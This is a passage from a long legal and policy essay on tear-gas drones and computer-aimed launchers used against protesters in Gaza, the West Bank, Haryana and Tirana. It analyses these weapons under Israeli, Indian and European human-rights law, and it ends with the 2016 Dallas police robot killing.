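There is much less evidence on doses. Gaza's health ministry counted at least 980 people hurt by gas dropped on the protests on 14 May alone, but this count does not show how much gas anyone breathed. Several witnesses told the UN Human Rights Council's commission that the gas caused convulsions and seemed stronger than usual. The commission lacked the time and resources to investigate this. It noted that heavy exposure to tear gas had killed people elsewhere, but it knew of no such death at the fence protests.

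Deaths from canister strikes are better documented. Jamal Afana, aged 15, was standing with friends about 50 metres from the fence on 11 May while soldiers launched gas from vehicles, rifles and drones. He moved closer, and a canister struck the back of his head. He died the next day. The commission did not establish which weapon had launched the canister. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem (2019) reported that by the end of June 2019, canisters that hit people in the head or face had killed at least seven Palestinians at the protests, four of them minors. Hospitals had treated more than 1,600 people for direct hits. These totals include canisters launched by all methods, so drones' share of the harm is unknown.

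Bullets did far more damage than gas. *The UN Independent Commission of Inquiry on the 2018 Gaza protests* attributes 183 of the 189 deaths at the 2018 demonstrations to live ammunition. The best argument for gas drones is that they would have saved many lives if they had replaced the snipers, but the army used both at the fence.

### Why gas from above is hard to control

Police who fire gas from the ground usually stand on one side of a crowd, so people can see where the gas comes from and which way to run. A drone can release gas anywhere above them, so there is no obvious direction of escape. At a protest near the West Bank settlement of Beit El in May 2018, at least four drones hovered overhead, and a protester said people ran in all directions without knowing where to go. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights describe similar scenes in photographs from the al-Aqsa mosque compound in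 Jerusalem, where Israeli police dropped gas on worshippers in April and May 2022. Police had first used the drones on Israeli citizens in January 2022, at a Bedouin protest in the Negev desert.

The wind in Gaza made escape harder still. Gas that a drone drops into the middle of a crowd drifts east, through the people in front and towards the fence. Anyone who runs with the wind to get ahead of the gas runs towards the soldiers, who may take this for an attempt to cross the fence.

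The amount of gas a person takes in depends on its concentration and how long they stay in it. The controller chooses how many capsules to drop but cannot control how long people remain in the cloud, which depends on wind, obstacles, age and fitness. An officer at street level may notice that a child has fallen or that a gate is shut, and can stop firing or open the gate, but a camera overhead shows mostly smoke. If several drones drop gas in turn, each controller may know only about their own capsules, so someone has to track the total.

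A falling canister is also dangerous in itself, because an object dropped from 10 to 20 metres lands at about 50 to 70 kilometres an hour. Israeli orders forbid soldiers and police to fire gas projectiles directly at a person's body. Soldiers can easily follow this rule with a rifle-mounted launcher by aiming over people's heads, but a canister dropped over a dense crowd will land on people.

The makers and the army say that the drones are accurate. ISPRA promised "maximum accuracy" and minimal injuries (Army Recognition, *ADEX 2018*, 2018), and the army claimed "pinpoint accuracy" against people throwing rocks and bombs (Jerenberg, *New IDF drone disperses violent protests without endangering soldiers*, 2018). An unnamed spokesman for the Omega Research Foundation, which studies police weapons, agreed that a drone could in principle hover at a safe height and target individuals who pose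 a threat. But this accuracy applies only to where the canister lands. The gas spreads from there, so it is an area weapon however well the pilot aims. An Israeli police spokesman said the drones could release gas over "areas that we want to prevent protesters from reaching", a use that does not target individuals (Ynet, *New drone technology drops tear gas on Gaza protesters*).

Using gas also limits which law a government can rely on. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for policing, in "types and quantities" that suit that purpose, as Omega Research Foundation's *Tear Gassing by Remote Control* explains. Israel has not joined the convention, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the ban binding on all states as customary law. A government that drops tear gas on a crowd from a drone is therefore claiming to police the crowd,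 and it cannot consistently defend the same flight under the looser rules for attacks in war.

### The launchers in Hebron and al-Aroub

In September 2022 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had installed a remote-controlled launcher over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, where soldiers and Palestinians often clash. It can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022). The army called it a pilot. It said the system would not fire live bullets and would use only sponge-tipped ones during the trial, according to a summary by Yole Group, a market research firm.

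Two months later the Associated Press visited al-Aroub, a refugee camp in the southern West Bank, where the army had put a pair of similar turrets on a guard tower. McNeil (2022), *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, gives the fullest account of how they work. Smart Shooter, an Israeli company that makes aiming systems for small arms, manufactures the turrets. Soldiers inside the tower watch the crowd through the turrets' cameras. A soldier picks a person and a munition, and the software tracks that person and can lock the barrel onto a particular part of the body. After the soldier presses a button, the system fires only once the software has adjusted for distance, wind speed and velocity.

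These launchers are computer-aimed, not autonomous. The software calculates how to hit the target, and perhaps the exact moment to fire, but the soldier decides whom to shoot, with what, and whether to shoot at all. Michal Mor, Smart Shooter's chief executive, said there was always "a man in the loop" to decide whether a target was legitimate.

Computer aiming could help soldiers obey the law when they fire sponge rounds. These rounds can cause grave injury if they hit the head or neck, so Israeli police rules allow officers to aim only at a rioter's lower body, and never at children, old people or pregnant women, according to the UN Human Rights Council's commission. A launcher that stays locked on a moving leg should hit fewer people in the face than a hand-held one aimed by a frightened soldier. The army makes this argument, and adds that the system spares bystanders and makes supervision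 easier. The argument is serious, although the claims come from the army and the company that sells the system. The software does not determine whether the person on the screen is a child or has just put down his stone, so the soldier has to judge both from a tower.

Aiming has almost no benefit when the munition is gas, and residents of al-Aroub complained mostly about gas. They told McNeil that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in it and fired without warning. A shopkeeper said people no longer opened their windows or doors. Kamel Abu Hishesh, a student, said that in almost nightly clashes the gun fired gas up and down the hill, faster than soldiers could. If these accounts are right, the army filled a neighbourhood with gas using a weapon that can follow one person's knee. The accounts don't prove this, but the army itself named tear gas among the munitions.

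Issa Amro, a Hebron activist, objected to the army testing a product on civilians and feared that someone might hack it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought automated systems could reduce violence because they aim better and have no emotions. He also expected that, without international rules, similar systems would carry lethal weapons before long. *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes how Israeli forces used small drones armed with semi-automatic guns during the later war in Gaza, though as weapons of war and not police equipment.

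### The ruling on live fire at the fence

In April 2018 six human rights groups filed two petitions asking Israel's Supreme Court to intervene in the army's open-fire rules at the Gaza fence. Yesh Din and three other groups wanted the judges to revoke any order that let soldiers shoot protesters who did not actually endanger lives. Adalah and Al-Mezan wanted a ban on using snipers or live ammunition to disperse crowds. The judges unanimously rejected both petitions in *Yesh Din and others v. Israel Defense Forces Chief of Staff* (2018) on 24 May, ten days after about 60 Palestinians had died in a single day of protests. The judgment mentions the gas drone once, as one of the "non-lethal means" issued to troops. The judges did not examine how the army used it.

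The judges also did not see the rules they were ruling on, because the army had classified them. The government offered to show them the rules, together with secret intelligence and explanations, without the petitioners present. The petitioners would agree only if the judges saw the rules without the explanations. The judges thought this would be useless and applied a presumption that the army had acted lawfully.

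The lead opinion, by Deputy President Hanan Melcer, combined policing law with the law of war. Melcer reasoned that the law of war governs because Israel and Hamas are in an armed conflict, and that it contains two sets of rules, one for fighting and one for keeping order. The rules for keeping order applied to the protests by default, and they allow potentially lethal force only as a last resort against an actual danger to life or limb. A protester seen carrying a bomb would fall under the rules for fighting. Up to this point, the UN Human Rights Council's commission broadly agreed that both sets of rules could apply side by side.

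The dispute is over Melcer's view that the danger could come from one person or "from an action of masses". On this view, soldiers who had tried warnings and less-lethal weapons could shoot a "central rioter" or "central inciter" in the legs to remove a danger posed by the crowd as a whole, even if that person was not about to hurt anybody. Melcer also set aside the UN's Basic Principles as irrelevant to events of this kind. "Collectivizing Threat", by the legal scholar Eliav Lieblich, analyzed Israel's position a week before the ruling (listed in Libman 2021).

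Two of the judges had doubts about the category of inciters despite the result. President Esther Hayut wrote that the government had cited nothing that grounded it in international law, though individual shootings might still be justified. Melcer said that the judges had no concrete information about who the inciters were, what they had done or whether they posed an imminent danger. Justice Neal Hendel defended the category, arguing that soldiers do much less harm to everybody else when they single out the people who drive a riot.

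Nine months later the army published examples of what made someone a "key instigator" or "key rioter", which the UN Human Rights Council's commission quotes. The examples include directing people to place and burn tyres, getting others to pull at the barbed wire, and moving through the crowd while talking into a radio before joining a group that pulled at the wire. The army also said that a sniper might wait until such a person had moved away from the crowd or was resting, so that the shot would hit the leg and nobody else.

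The commission considered this incompatible with the rule of imminent threat. The soldiers had body armour and automatic rifles and stood behind earth banks, usually dozens of metres from the crowd. The nearest Israeli community was at least 800 metres away. Burning a tyre or holding a radio did not put anyone's life in immediate danger. The commission described a 16-year-old boy who tied a rope to the barbed wire, came under fire and hid. When he came out a few minutes later, a sniper shot him in the chest and killed him. In all, soldiers wounded 4,903 people in the legs with live ammunition.

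The IDF's *The Gaza Border Events* (2019) overstates the judgment by presenting it as a finding for the state on both the facts and the law. The judges accepted a description of rules they had not read and declined to examine how soldiers had applied those rules, leaving that to the army's own inquiries. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Supreme Court Dismisses a Petition Against Gaza Rules of Engagement* calls some of the judgment's positions on international law "less than clear" and points to differences between the three judges.

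A more persuasive defence of the ruling rests on the facts of the border. Hayut stressed that Israel could not arrest anyone on the Gaza side. The judges had evidence of grenades, explosive devices and gunfire from within the crowds, and on 14 May about 45,000 people gathered at 13 places along a fence that a person could cut through in seconds. A commander who waited until hundreds of people were across might have faced a far bloodier choice. That could justify shooting someone while they led a rush at the fence, but not while they rested, since the army chooses that moment because the danger has paused.

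### Software that would pick out instigators

Humans picked out the instigators at the fence. Snipers worked in small teams, usually with a spotter, and a senior commander had to approve each use of live fire. But the army's examples of instigators somewhat resemble criteria that software could apply. A camera system could look for someone who moves through a crowd holding a radio, or whom others follow towards the wire. It could then mark that person for the operator of a launcher like the one in Hebron, who would only have to approve the shot.

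Such software would detect movements, but the category depends on influence. A steward urging people to move back also walks through the crowd with a radio, and people turn towards him. Medics and reporters move in similar ways. The software would also make it easier to shoot people after they have stopped taking part. A spotter may lose sight of a person who sits down behind a barrier, but a tracking system can keep the label on them for the rest of the afternoon, just as the launcher in the city square goes on tracking a stone-thrower who has walked away.

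The fewer attack leaders in a crowd, the larger the share of the software's identifications that are wrong. Suppose that 45 people in a crowd of 45,000 are leading an attack on the fence, and that the software recognises 95 per cent of them and wrongly marks 1 per cent of everyone else. It would mark about 43 leaders and about 450 other people. An operator who approved every suggestion would be wrong more than nine times out of ten, even though the software's maker could truthfully call it 99 per cent accurate.

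The ruling would offer some protection to an army that used such a system. The army could classify the system's settings, as the Israeli army classified its open-fire rules, and judges who could not see them might again presume that they were lawful. But the judges in 2018 distinguished the content of the rules, which they could review, from soldiers' application of them in the field, which they left to the army. That distinction is weaker for software because its settings are both the rule and much of its application. The system's logs could also provide information that Melcer said the judges lacked, including what each marked person had done before the shot.

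Hayut's reasoning would be much weaker in Hebron. She relied on Israel's lack of physical control over the Gaza side of the fence, and she contrasted this with riots in occupied territory, where soldiers can arrest and question people. The launchers in Hebron and al-Aroub stand in occupied territory, so if software there marked a man as the leader of a riot, soldiers could arrest him.

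## Tear gas from drones over protests in India and Albania

Police in the northern Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on protesting farmers in February 2024. By many accounts, Albanian police did the same to a crowd in Tirana in November 2026. Nothing in the reports suggests that software chose where the gas fell, so both forces seem to have used remotely operated systems. Neither place was in an armed conflict, so nobody could argue, as Israel did over the Gaza fence, that the law of war allowed the police to use more force. Protesters in India rely on the constitution and the criminal procedure code, while those in Albania can rely on the European Convention on Human Rights as well as domestic law.

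### The farmers' march at Shambhu

More than 200 farmers' unions backed the "Dilli Chalo" ("Let's go to Delhi") march, whose demands included a legal guarantee of minimum crop prices. Farmers from Punjab had to cross Haryana to reach the capital, and police stopped them at Shambhu, a highway crossing between the two states about 200 km north of Delhi. According to Amnesty International's *India* (2024), the authorities had banned gatherings of more than four people in 15 Haryana districts, cut off the internet in at least seven and blocked the road with concrete, iron nails and barbed wire.

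On 13 February some farmers began pushing the barricades aside. Haryana police fired gas from the ground and dropped more from drones. Police sources said officers used at least 4,500 grenades in six hours, about one every five seconds. That total covers both methods, so it does not show how much gas came from the air. Farm leaders alleged that some of the grenades fell on elderly farmers waiting further back beside the tractor-trailers.

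Accounts differ on how violent the crowd was. Haryana police said they used gas because people had thrown stones at officers, according to the Press Trust of India's *Farmers' march* (2024). Amnesty considered the march peaceful and did not count pushing barricades as violence. Reuters' *Kites battle drones as farmers take on police during India protests* (2024) described two days of "pitched battles". If that is right, Amnesty understated the violence by people at the front, though its description may still fit the people beside the tractors.

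A police official said the drones could deliver shells further than the usual guns, according to the Indian news site Scroll. The Israeli army had given a similar reason in Gaza. The extra range also creates the legal difficulty, because a drone can reach anyone in the crowd, while a launcher on the ground mostly reaches the people nearest the barricade, who are the most likely to be throwing things.

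Tejvir Singh, a farmer who was there, told Scroll that the crowd did not at first understand where the shells were coming from. It was too noisy to hear the drones, and when people spotted them, they took them for cameras. Scroll could not confirm whether the drones that carried gas had cameras. This matters for individual assessment because, without a camera, the operator would have had to rely on a distant view of the crowd or on somebody else's view.

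The farmers soon began flying kites to snag the drones and, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), wore swimming goggles against the gas. A week later a photographer took a picture of a man aiming a slingshot at a drone. A drone brought down by a kite or slingshot falls on whoever is underneath, possibly with its load of grenades, and police who fly one low over an angry crowd should plan for that.

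### The supplier and the state border

The drones came from Drone Imaging and Information Service of Haryana Limited (DRIISHYA), a state-owned company founded in 2021. Outlook India quotes a government press release from April 2023 that lists the drones' purposes as surveying infrastructure, monitoring crops and watching sensitive areas, with no mention of gassing crowds. Chandran (2024), in *India Clamps Down on Dissent with Drones*, instead attributes the drones to the Border Security Force, a federal body that had unveiled a drone-mounted gas launcher in 2022. Both accounts would be right if police had fitted the federal launcher to the state company's drones, but that is a guess.

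Few rules covered these flights. India's civil aviation ministry issued drone rules in March 2021 that included duties to protect privacy, and a month later it exempted every state police force from them. Looser Drone Rules issued later that year dropped the privacy provisions. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote to the Haryana authorities that the new rules set no standards for government agencies, and that the police flights were "unregulated", disproportionate and unconstitutional. The letter's strongest point is the lack of standards. Aviation rules would not normally say when police may use gas, but some published rule should, and neither the police nor the state government seems to have pointed to one that covered dropping it from the air.

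Punjab objected to the drone entering its territory. On 14 February Showkat Ahmed Parray, the top administrator of Punjab's Patiala district, told PTI that he had written to his counterpart in Ambala, Haryana, asking him not to send the drone into Punjab. Farmers had complained that it dropped canisters on them while they stood well inside Punjab. Parray said that Haryana then restricted the drone's movements along the border.

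The state border matters legally because Indian police forces belong to the states, and under the constitution the police of one state may not exercise their powers in another without its consent. An officer on foot notices when he crosses a state line because the other state's police are standing there, but a drone pilot has at most a map. If the farmers' account is accurate, Haryana's officers had no power to disperse those people, whether or not they were violent. A virtual boundary in the drone's software could have prevented the flight, but it could not have stopped gas released just short of the line from drifting across.

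Amnesty argued that police had no good reason to disperse the march, and that they should never use drones for tear gas, because people may breathe too much of it, panic and fail to see which way to run. The first argument depends on the disputed facts about stones. The second would apply even to a riot, and Singh's account supports the point about direction. The claim about excessive doses is plausible but unproven at Shambhu, where nobody published how much of the tear gas came from drones.

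### The power to disperse a crowd in India

Police at Shambhu acted under section 129 of the Code of Criminal Procedure of 1973. It allowed an executive magistrate (a civil administrator with public-order powers) or a senior officer from the police station to order an "unlawful assembly", or any group of five or more people likely to disturb the peace, to disperse. If they did not go, or showed by their conduct that they were determined to stay, the official could disperse them by force. A new code replaced the old one in July 2024 and kept these provisions almost unchanged.

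Section 129 sets no limit on how much force the police may use, although a neighbouring section requires soldiers who help clear a crowd to use as little force as the task allows. Judges have set limits instead. In *Karam Singh v. Hardayal Singh* (1979), the Punjab and Haryana High Court listed three conditions for using force: the assembly must be unlawful or likely to disturb the peace, a magistrate must have ordered it to disperse, and the people must have failed to leave.

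The Supreme Court went further in its *Ramlila Maidan* ruling of 2012. In June 2011 thousands of followers of the yoga teacher Baba Ramdev were camping in a tent in Delhi to protest against corruption. Police withdrew permission for the camp late in the evening, went in after midnight while people slept, and used batons, water cannon and tear gas. One woman later died of her injuries. The judges found no emergency that could justify clearing the tent at night. They ordered compensation and told the authorities to act against officers who had exceeded their powers, including by using tear gas excessively. They also found that the organisers had contributed to the harm and made them pay a quarter of the compensation.

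*Anita Thakur v. Government of Jammu and Kashmir* (2016) concerned a protest march that police stopped in 2007. The judges accepted that marchers had turned violent first, so some force was justified. But they faulted the police for continuing to beat people after bringing them under control, and awarded compensation to three of the injured. The ruling comes close to requiring that force be necessary at the moment it is used, even if the crowd was violent earlier.

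Together these rulings provide a workable test for gas drones. At Shambhu, a court would ask whether a magistrate or qualified officer ordered the farmers to disperse, whether they could hear the order over the noise that drowned out the drones, and whether the people under each drop were still part of the disorder. The police have the better argument about the people at the barricade, who could see what was in front of them and pushed on. Someone resting by a tractor hundreds of metres back had probably not refused any order.

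### Approval to prosecute

Unlike compensation claims, criminal cases against the police for dispersing a crowd need government approval. Section 132 of the old code required this for prosecuting any act "purporting to be done" under the dispersal power, and the new code has the same rule. The state government decides whether police can be prosecuted, and the central government decides for soldiers. Under the section, an officer who acts in good faith commits no offence, and the same protection covers a civilian who helps at an officer's request. If a DRIISHYA employee had flown the drones for the police, that employee could probably have claimed this protection.

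The argument for the rule is that without some check on prosecutions, any angry participant in a riot could keep a constable in court for years for helping to disperse it. The difficulty is that the government deciding whether a case proceeds may itself be involved. Haryana's government sealed the border, owned the company that supplied the drones and would have decided whether anyone should stand trial for flying them.

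The rule restricts prosecution in court but not police investigation, so judges can order an inquiry without the state's permission. In *Nagraj v. State of Mysore*, a ruling from the 1960s, the Supreme Court held that judges look first at what the complaint alleges. A complaint that describes a plain assault can go ahead, but the case must stop if the evidence later shows that the officer was dispersing an unlawful assembly. The protection also covers acts that only purport to fall under the dispersal power, so an officer who sent a drone over the state border by mistake might still be protected.

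### The court case that left out the drones

Members of the public took the dispute to the Punjab and Haryana High Court soon after the first clashes. On 21 February 2024, during the protests, Shubhkaran Singh, a 22-year-old farmer, died of a gunshot wound. Farmers blamed Haryana police. Amnesty International called for an independent and impartial investigation, and on 7 March the High Court set up a committee under a retired judge to investigate the death. Haryana appealed to the Supreme Court.

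In a broader order on 10 July, the High Court gave Haryana a week to remove its barricades because they were inconveniencing the public, The Wire reported. The judges had also received a forensic report that found shotgun pellets had hit Singh. Another report established that he had been standing on the Haryana side of the line, so the judges held that Haryana had jurisdiction. They put Satish Balan, the police commissioner of Jhajjar district in Haryana, in charge of investigating the shot, which Haryana police had allegedly fired.

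Haryana appealed again, and the Supreme Court handled the appeals together. In September 2024 it appointed a committee, headed by another retired judge, to deal with the farmers' demands. The latest substantive step is the court's order of 27 February 2026 in *State of Haryana & Anr. versus Uday Pratap Singh & Ors* (2026). The Chief Justice and Justice Joymalya Bagchi recorded that traffic was moving again at Shambhu and at Khanauri, another blocked crossing. They gave the committee four weeks to deliver its recommendations in a sealed cover, said the time was right to close the case, and listed it again for 10 April.

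That order does not mention drones or police force, and The Wire's account of the July 2024 order does not mention drones either. It seems, then, that no court has ruled on whether Haryana could lawfully use drones to drop tear gas on the farmers. The litigation began over a crackdown but became a case about a blocked road and crop prices, and the judges saw little left to decide once the road was open.

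On 30 August 2025, without waiting for a ruling, Haryana's police demonstrated a "contactless" crowd-control system at a parade ground in Madhuban, with two companies of officers and three riot vehicles. PTI's *Haryana Police presents live demo of 'drone-based contactless' law and order management* (2025) quotes the state's police chief, Shatrujeet Kapur, who called drones particularly successful during the farmers' protest and said that only limited and proportionate force was appropriate against fellow citizens. Kapur also said the police had prepared a standard operating procedure. According to The Tribune, the plan is for drones to broadcast a warning, then spray protesters with indelible ink so that police can identify them later, and drop tear gas if the crowd still does not leave.

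The plan fixes part of what went wrong in 2024, because a loudspeaker overhead might reach people whom an officer at the barricade could not. The ink is more doubtful because the spray marks everybody within a few metres, so a stain shows only where a person stood, not what they did. Police may say that staying after an order to disperse is itself an offence, but then they need to show that the stained person heard the order and could leave.

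Another senior officer, Sibash Kabiraj, said the system would use artificial intelligence and help police identify "sensitive situations" in time to act. He did not say whether software would advise the pilot to move from ink to gas. If it did, the pilot would be relying on the software's assessment of the crowd, and the record of the 2024 protest suggests that people on the ground were already hard to assess.

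### What happened in Tirana

The protests in Albania began in May 2026 over plans for a luxury resort on an Adriatic island, a project linked to the family of US President Donald Trump. The movement was called the "Flamingo Revolution" after the protected birds that live on the island. Students joined in September, and by November protesters were demanding that Prime Minister Edi Rama resign. Relations with the police were already bad. Tirana Times' *In The Shadow of the Police Uniform* (2026), published four days before the events in question, describes allegations of violence and arbitrary detention at the October protests and recalls the police killing of Klodian Rasha in 2020.

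Thousands of people gathered in Tirana on 28 November, Albania's Independence Day, and some tried to reach the prime minister's offices. According to the Associated Press, as quoted in Oslobođenje's *Sukobi u Tirani na Dan nezavisnosti* (2026), some threw stones at police and attacked street cameras and government windows with wooden sticks. The Ukrainian agency UNN, in *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026), also reported fireworks and petrol bombs.

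There is good evidence that police dropped gas from drones. At about five in the afternoon, 24 Orë's *Tymi mbulon sheshin “Skënderbej”, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët* (2026) reported drones over the protesters in Skanderbeg Square, the city's main square. Gazeta Telegraf's *Jo vetëm nga toka, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës edhe me dron* (2026) reported the same day that police were using drones as well as water cannon and gas from the ground. Videos also circulated online. UNN gives the date as 29 November, when there was a second demonstration, but the Albanian reports from the day itself are more reliable on the date. UNN also reported that officials had not yet confirmed the use of drones, and police do not seem to have given an account of the flights in the first days of December.

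Much less is certain about the rest. Gazeta Shqip reported an allegation from the scene that the drones came without prior warning. This does not establish whether police had warned people about gas in general, which might be enough if people could hear the warning. The evidence on equipment is a photograph of the SPECRYS part from the crashed drone, with the serial number 304. It does not show who sold the device, when, or how many the police own. The newspaper asked the police those questions and two more important ones: what protocol authorises the use of gas from the air over peaceful protesters, reporters and passers-by, and on what legal basis.

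Nobody has attributed an injury to a drone. UNN, citing local media, reported 61 injured, and Heute's *72 Verletzte! Eskalation bei Protesten in Albanien* (2026) counted 72 over the weekend. OBCT's *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026) reported that one protester was in hospital in critical condition. 24 Orë's *Policët qëllojnë gazetarin Lorin Kadiu me bombolë gazi gjatë protestës* (2026) reported that a gas canister hit the journalist Lorin Kadiu in the leg while he was covering the protest. It blames police officers and does not mention a drone. The figures include injuries from stones, batons and water cannon as well as gas, and it is unclear how many of the injured were police.

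By 30 November the opposition Freedom Party, which had an interest in the outcome, had asked parliament to set up a commission of inquiry into police conduct at the protests. There was no sign of a criminal or independent investigation into the drones in the days after the protest.

*Shqipëria, vendi i parë në Evropë që thyen tabunë* (Burimi, 2026) presents Albania as the first country in Europe to use gas drones. This may be true, but it is hard to verify because police forces do not publish lists of such flights, and a single earlier use in a small town would disprove it. It also depends on whether Europe includes Turkey, Russia or the overseas territories of European states. *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (Sula, 2026) claims only that the Albanian police had never used them before. This narrower claim is safer to repeat, and the legal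 analysis does not depend on the broader one.

### What the European Convention requires

Albania ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1996, so people in Tirana can complain to the European Court of Human Rights once they have tried the Albanian courts. Article 2 protects the right to life. It permits potentially lethal force only if it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot by lawful action. In *McCann*, the case about the soldiers who shot suspected bombers, the Court held that "absolutely" sets a stricter test than the necessity test for limits on assembly or speech. The test also applies to the planning of an operation, and the Court found that Britain's planning had failed it.

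*Güleç v. Turkey* (1998) applied this test to a protest. In 1991, security forces fired a machine gun mounted on an armoured vehicle during disorder in the south-eastern town of İdil, and a bullet fragment killed fifteen-year-old Ahmet Güleç. The forces had no truncheons, shields, water cannon, rubber bullets or tear gas. The judges found this "incomprehensible and unacceptable" in a region under a state of emergency, where the authorities must have expected trouble. A government therefore cannot defend the use of a machine gun by arguing that its forces had nothing else if it failed to equip them.

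The ruling that most favours the police is *Giuliani and Gaggio v. Italy* (2011). During the 2001 G8 summit in Genoa, protesters surrounded a stuck police jeep. Carlo Giuliani picked up a fire extinguisher and approached it, and an injured, frightened officer inside shot him dead. The Court's Grand Chamber found no violation in the shooting by thirteen votes to four, holding that the officer honestly believed it was absolutely necessary. It also found no violation in Italy's planning of the operation, by ten votes to seven, accepting that police could not foresee everything in a moving riot. The seven dissenters thought Italy should not have sent a young, shaken officer into that position with live ammunition.

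Gas rarely kills, so most gas cases fall under Article 3, which forbids inhuman and degrading treatment, or Article 11, on freedom of assembly. In *Abdullah Yaşa and Others v. Turkey* (2013), a canister had struck a thirteen-year-old boy in the face during riots in Diyarbakır. The judges found that firing canisters at a high angle is generally proper, but firing them straight at people is not, because a canister can seriously injure or kill. Turkey had no specific rules on canisters at the time, and the judges told it to strengthen its safeguards. They did not need to decide whether the boy had thrown stones, because shooting him in the face with a canister would have been unjustified even if he had.

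*İzci v. Turkey* (2013) followed a week later. Police had beaten and tear-gassed a woman at a peaceful Women's Day rally in Istanbul, and the prosecution of the officers eventually lapsed because it took too long. The judges noted the many similar cases from Turkey and called for clearer rules on force and tear gas, better training and supervision at demonstrations, and a proper review afterwards of whether the force was necessary, particularly when police had used it on people who did not resist.

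In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the Court considered a more extreme use of gas over a whole space. Russian forces had pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The Court accepted the decision to use gas but found a violation of the right to life because officials had planned the rescue and medical care badly. Tear gas in the open air is far less dangerous, but the ruling is still relevant to drones because a state can have good grounds to use gas and still break the law by failing to prepare for its effects.

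### Tirana under the Strasbourg cases

Unlike the Phoenix protesters in *Puente*, someone gassed in Skanderbeg Square would not have to show that police meant to restrain them. The Court would ask whether police had interfered with a peaceful assembly or caused suffering severe enough for Article 3, and then whether that was necessary.

The police would have a fairly strong case on necessity, because protesters threw petrol bombs and tried to reach the prime minister's offices, and the Strasbourg court gives officers some leeway in a riot. Albania could also cite *Güleç*, since it had bought less-lethal equipment and Turkey had not. But its officers already had water cannon and ground-launched gas in the same square, so the government would need to explain what the drones added. It could do so if the drones reached petrol-bombers whom the water cannon could not, but not if they merely carried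 gas to the peaceful rear of the crowd.

*Abdullah Yaşa* is harder to apply to drones because they drop canisters instead of firing them at an angle. Albania could argue that a canister dropped from 15 metres hits more slowly than one fired from a launcher, and that the judges condemned only direct fire. But the judges approved of high-angle fire because it makes serious injury less likely, and a drop onto a dense crowd does not have that advantage. The closer reading is that police need a rule on height, crowd density and drop points, whatever device they use. Nobody has reported how high the Tirana drones flew.

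The claim about rules looks the most promising. After *İzci*, a government has to show that clear instructions governed the use of gas. If Albania has a protocol for drones, publishing it would answer Gazeta Shqip and most of this complaint. If it has a protocol only for grenades and launchers, a court would have to decide whether officers could sensibly apply it from the air. If it has none, the state would probably lose on this point even if the gas had hit only people throwing petrol bombs. Planning would also weigh against the state, because the authorities bought the drones, trained pilots and decided to fly on a national holiday when the police expected large crowds. The haste that excused the officer in Genoa does not excuse those choices.

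The investigation may matter most. In *Ataykaya v. Turkey* (2014), an officer in a balaclava had killed a man with a gas canister in Diyarbakır, and nobody ever identified the officer. The judges found that the masks had made an effective investigation impossible and held Turkey responsible for that. A drone pilot is even better hidden, but a drone can keep a better record of what it did. An inquiry would need the flight logs, the video, the list of pilots, the number of canisters each drone released, and the name of whoever gave the order. It would also need medical records, so that doctors could tell canister wounds from other injuries. If the police have overwritten the video, that could count against the state.

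### Who must prove what, and who can be tried

Courts in both systems ask whether the force was necessary, and they would probably agree on facts as clear as those in *Anita Thakur*. They differ in how they handle unclear facts, such as those at Shambhu and in Tirana.

In India, a person seeking compensation can petition a High Court or the Supreme Court directly with sworn statements, photographs and medical papers, and the state responds with its own evidence. The judges can order the state to produce records, but they often decide on written evidence alone. When the facts are seriously disputed, they may send the person to an ordinary civil court, where the claimant must prove the case. A farmer exposed to tear gas at a protest would have to show that the gas came from a drone and that he was not part of the disorder.

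An applicant to the European Court of Human Rights must first show, to a high standard, that state agents caused the harm. The government must then justify the force, and if it alone holds the key evidence and does not produce it, the judges may draw conclusions against it. This favours people gassed by drones, because the police hold almost all the useful evidence. It would not help someone who cannot show that the gas came from the police, though the source of the gas is seldom in doubt.

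The Strasbourg Court cannot try a pilot or a police chief. It can only find that Albania broke the Convention and order it to pay. Indian courts can try an officer, but only if the state government approves the prosecution. In *Güleç*, a council of officials under the provincial governor had decided that nobody should stand trial, and the Strasbourg Court held that the council was not independent enough to investigate the security forces. Turkey's arrangement was not identical to India's, but Haryana's power to decide whether its own officers face trial has the same weakness.

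In the Court's view, Albania has no comparable excuse for failing to prosecute. It must run an investigation that could lead to the people responsible, including those who approved the purchase and wrote the instructions if they were at fault. But the Court ruled in *Abdullah Yaşa* seven years after the injury and in *İzci* eight years after, when the criminal courts could no longer try the officers involved. India's Supreme Court decided *Ramlila Maidan* in under nine months because its judges took up the case themselves after reading about it in the newspapers.

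## American rules for armed police robots, from Dallas to Massachusetts

The American debate over armed police robots began with an attack at a protest in Dallas, where police used a robot, though not on the protesters. Lawmakers have since written rules that differ mainly in which machines and weapons they cover. Hardly any of these rules depend on whether a person or a machine decides to fire, so their effect on autonomous systems depends on how they define their terms.

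### The killing in Dallas

On 7 July 2016, marchers in central Dallas protested the police killings of two Black men, Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota. As the march was ending, an army veteran named Micah Johnson opened fire on police officers. He killed five of them and injured nine other people, according to Har and Lauer's *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (2022). Police cornered him in a college building, where they negotiated and exchanged gunfire with him into the early morning. He said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs. Police then attached C-4, a military explosive, to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the explosive. This was the first time American police had killed a suspect with a robot.

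Officers chose the target, steered the robot and detonated the explosive, so it was a crude, remotely operated system rather than an autonomous one. David Brown, the city's police chief, said the next morning that police had seen no other option, because any other approach would have put officers in grave danger.

Under American law, a court would have judged the bomb that Dallas police delivered by robot in 2016 much as it judges a rifle shot. *Tennessee v. Garner* allows police to use deadly force against someone who poses a significant threat of death, and neither that ruling nor *Graham v. Connor* limits the means they may use.

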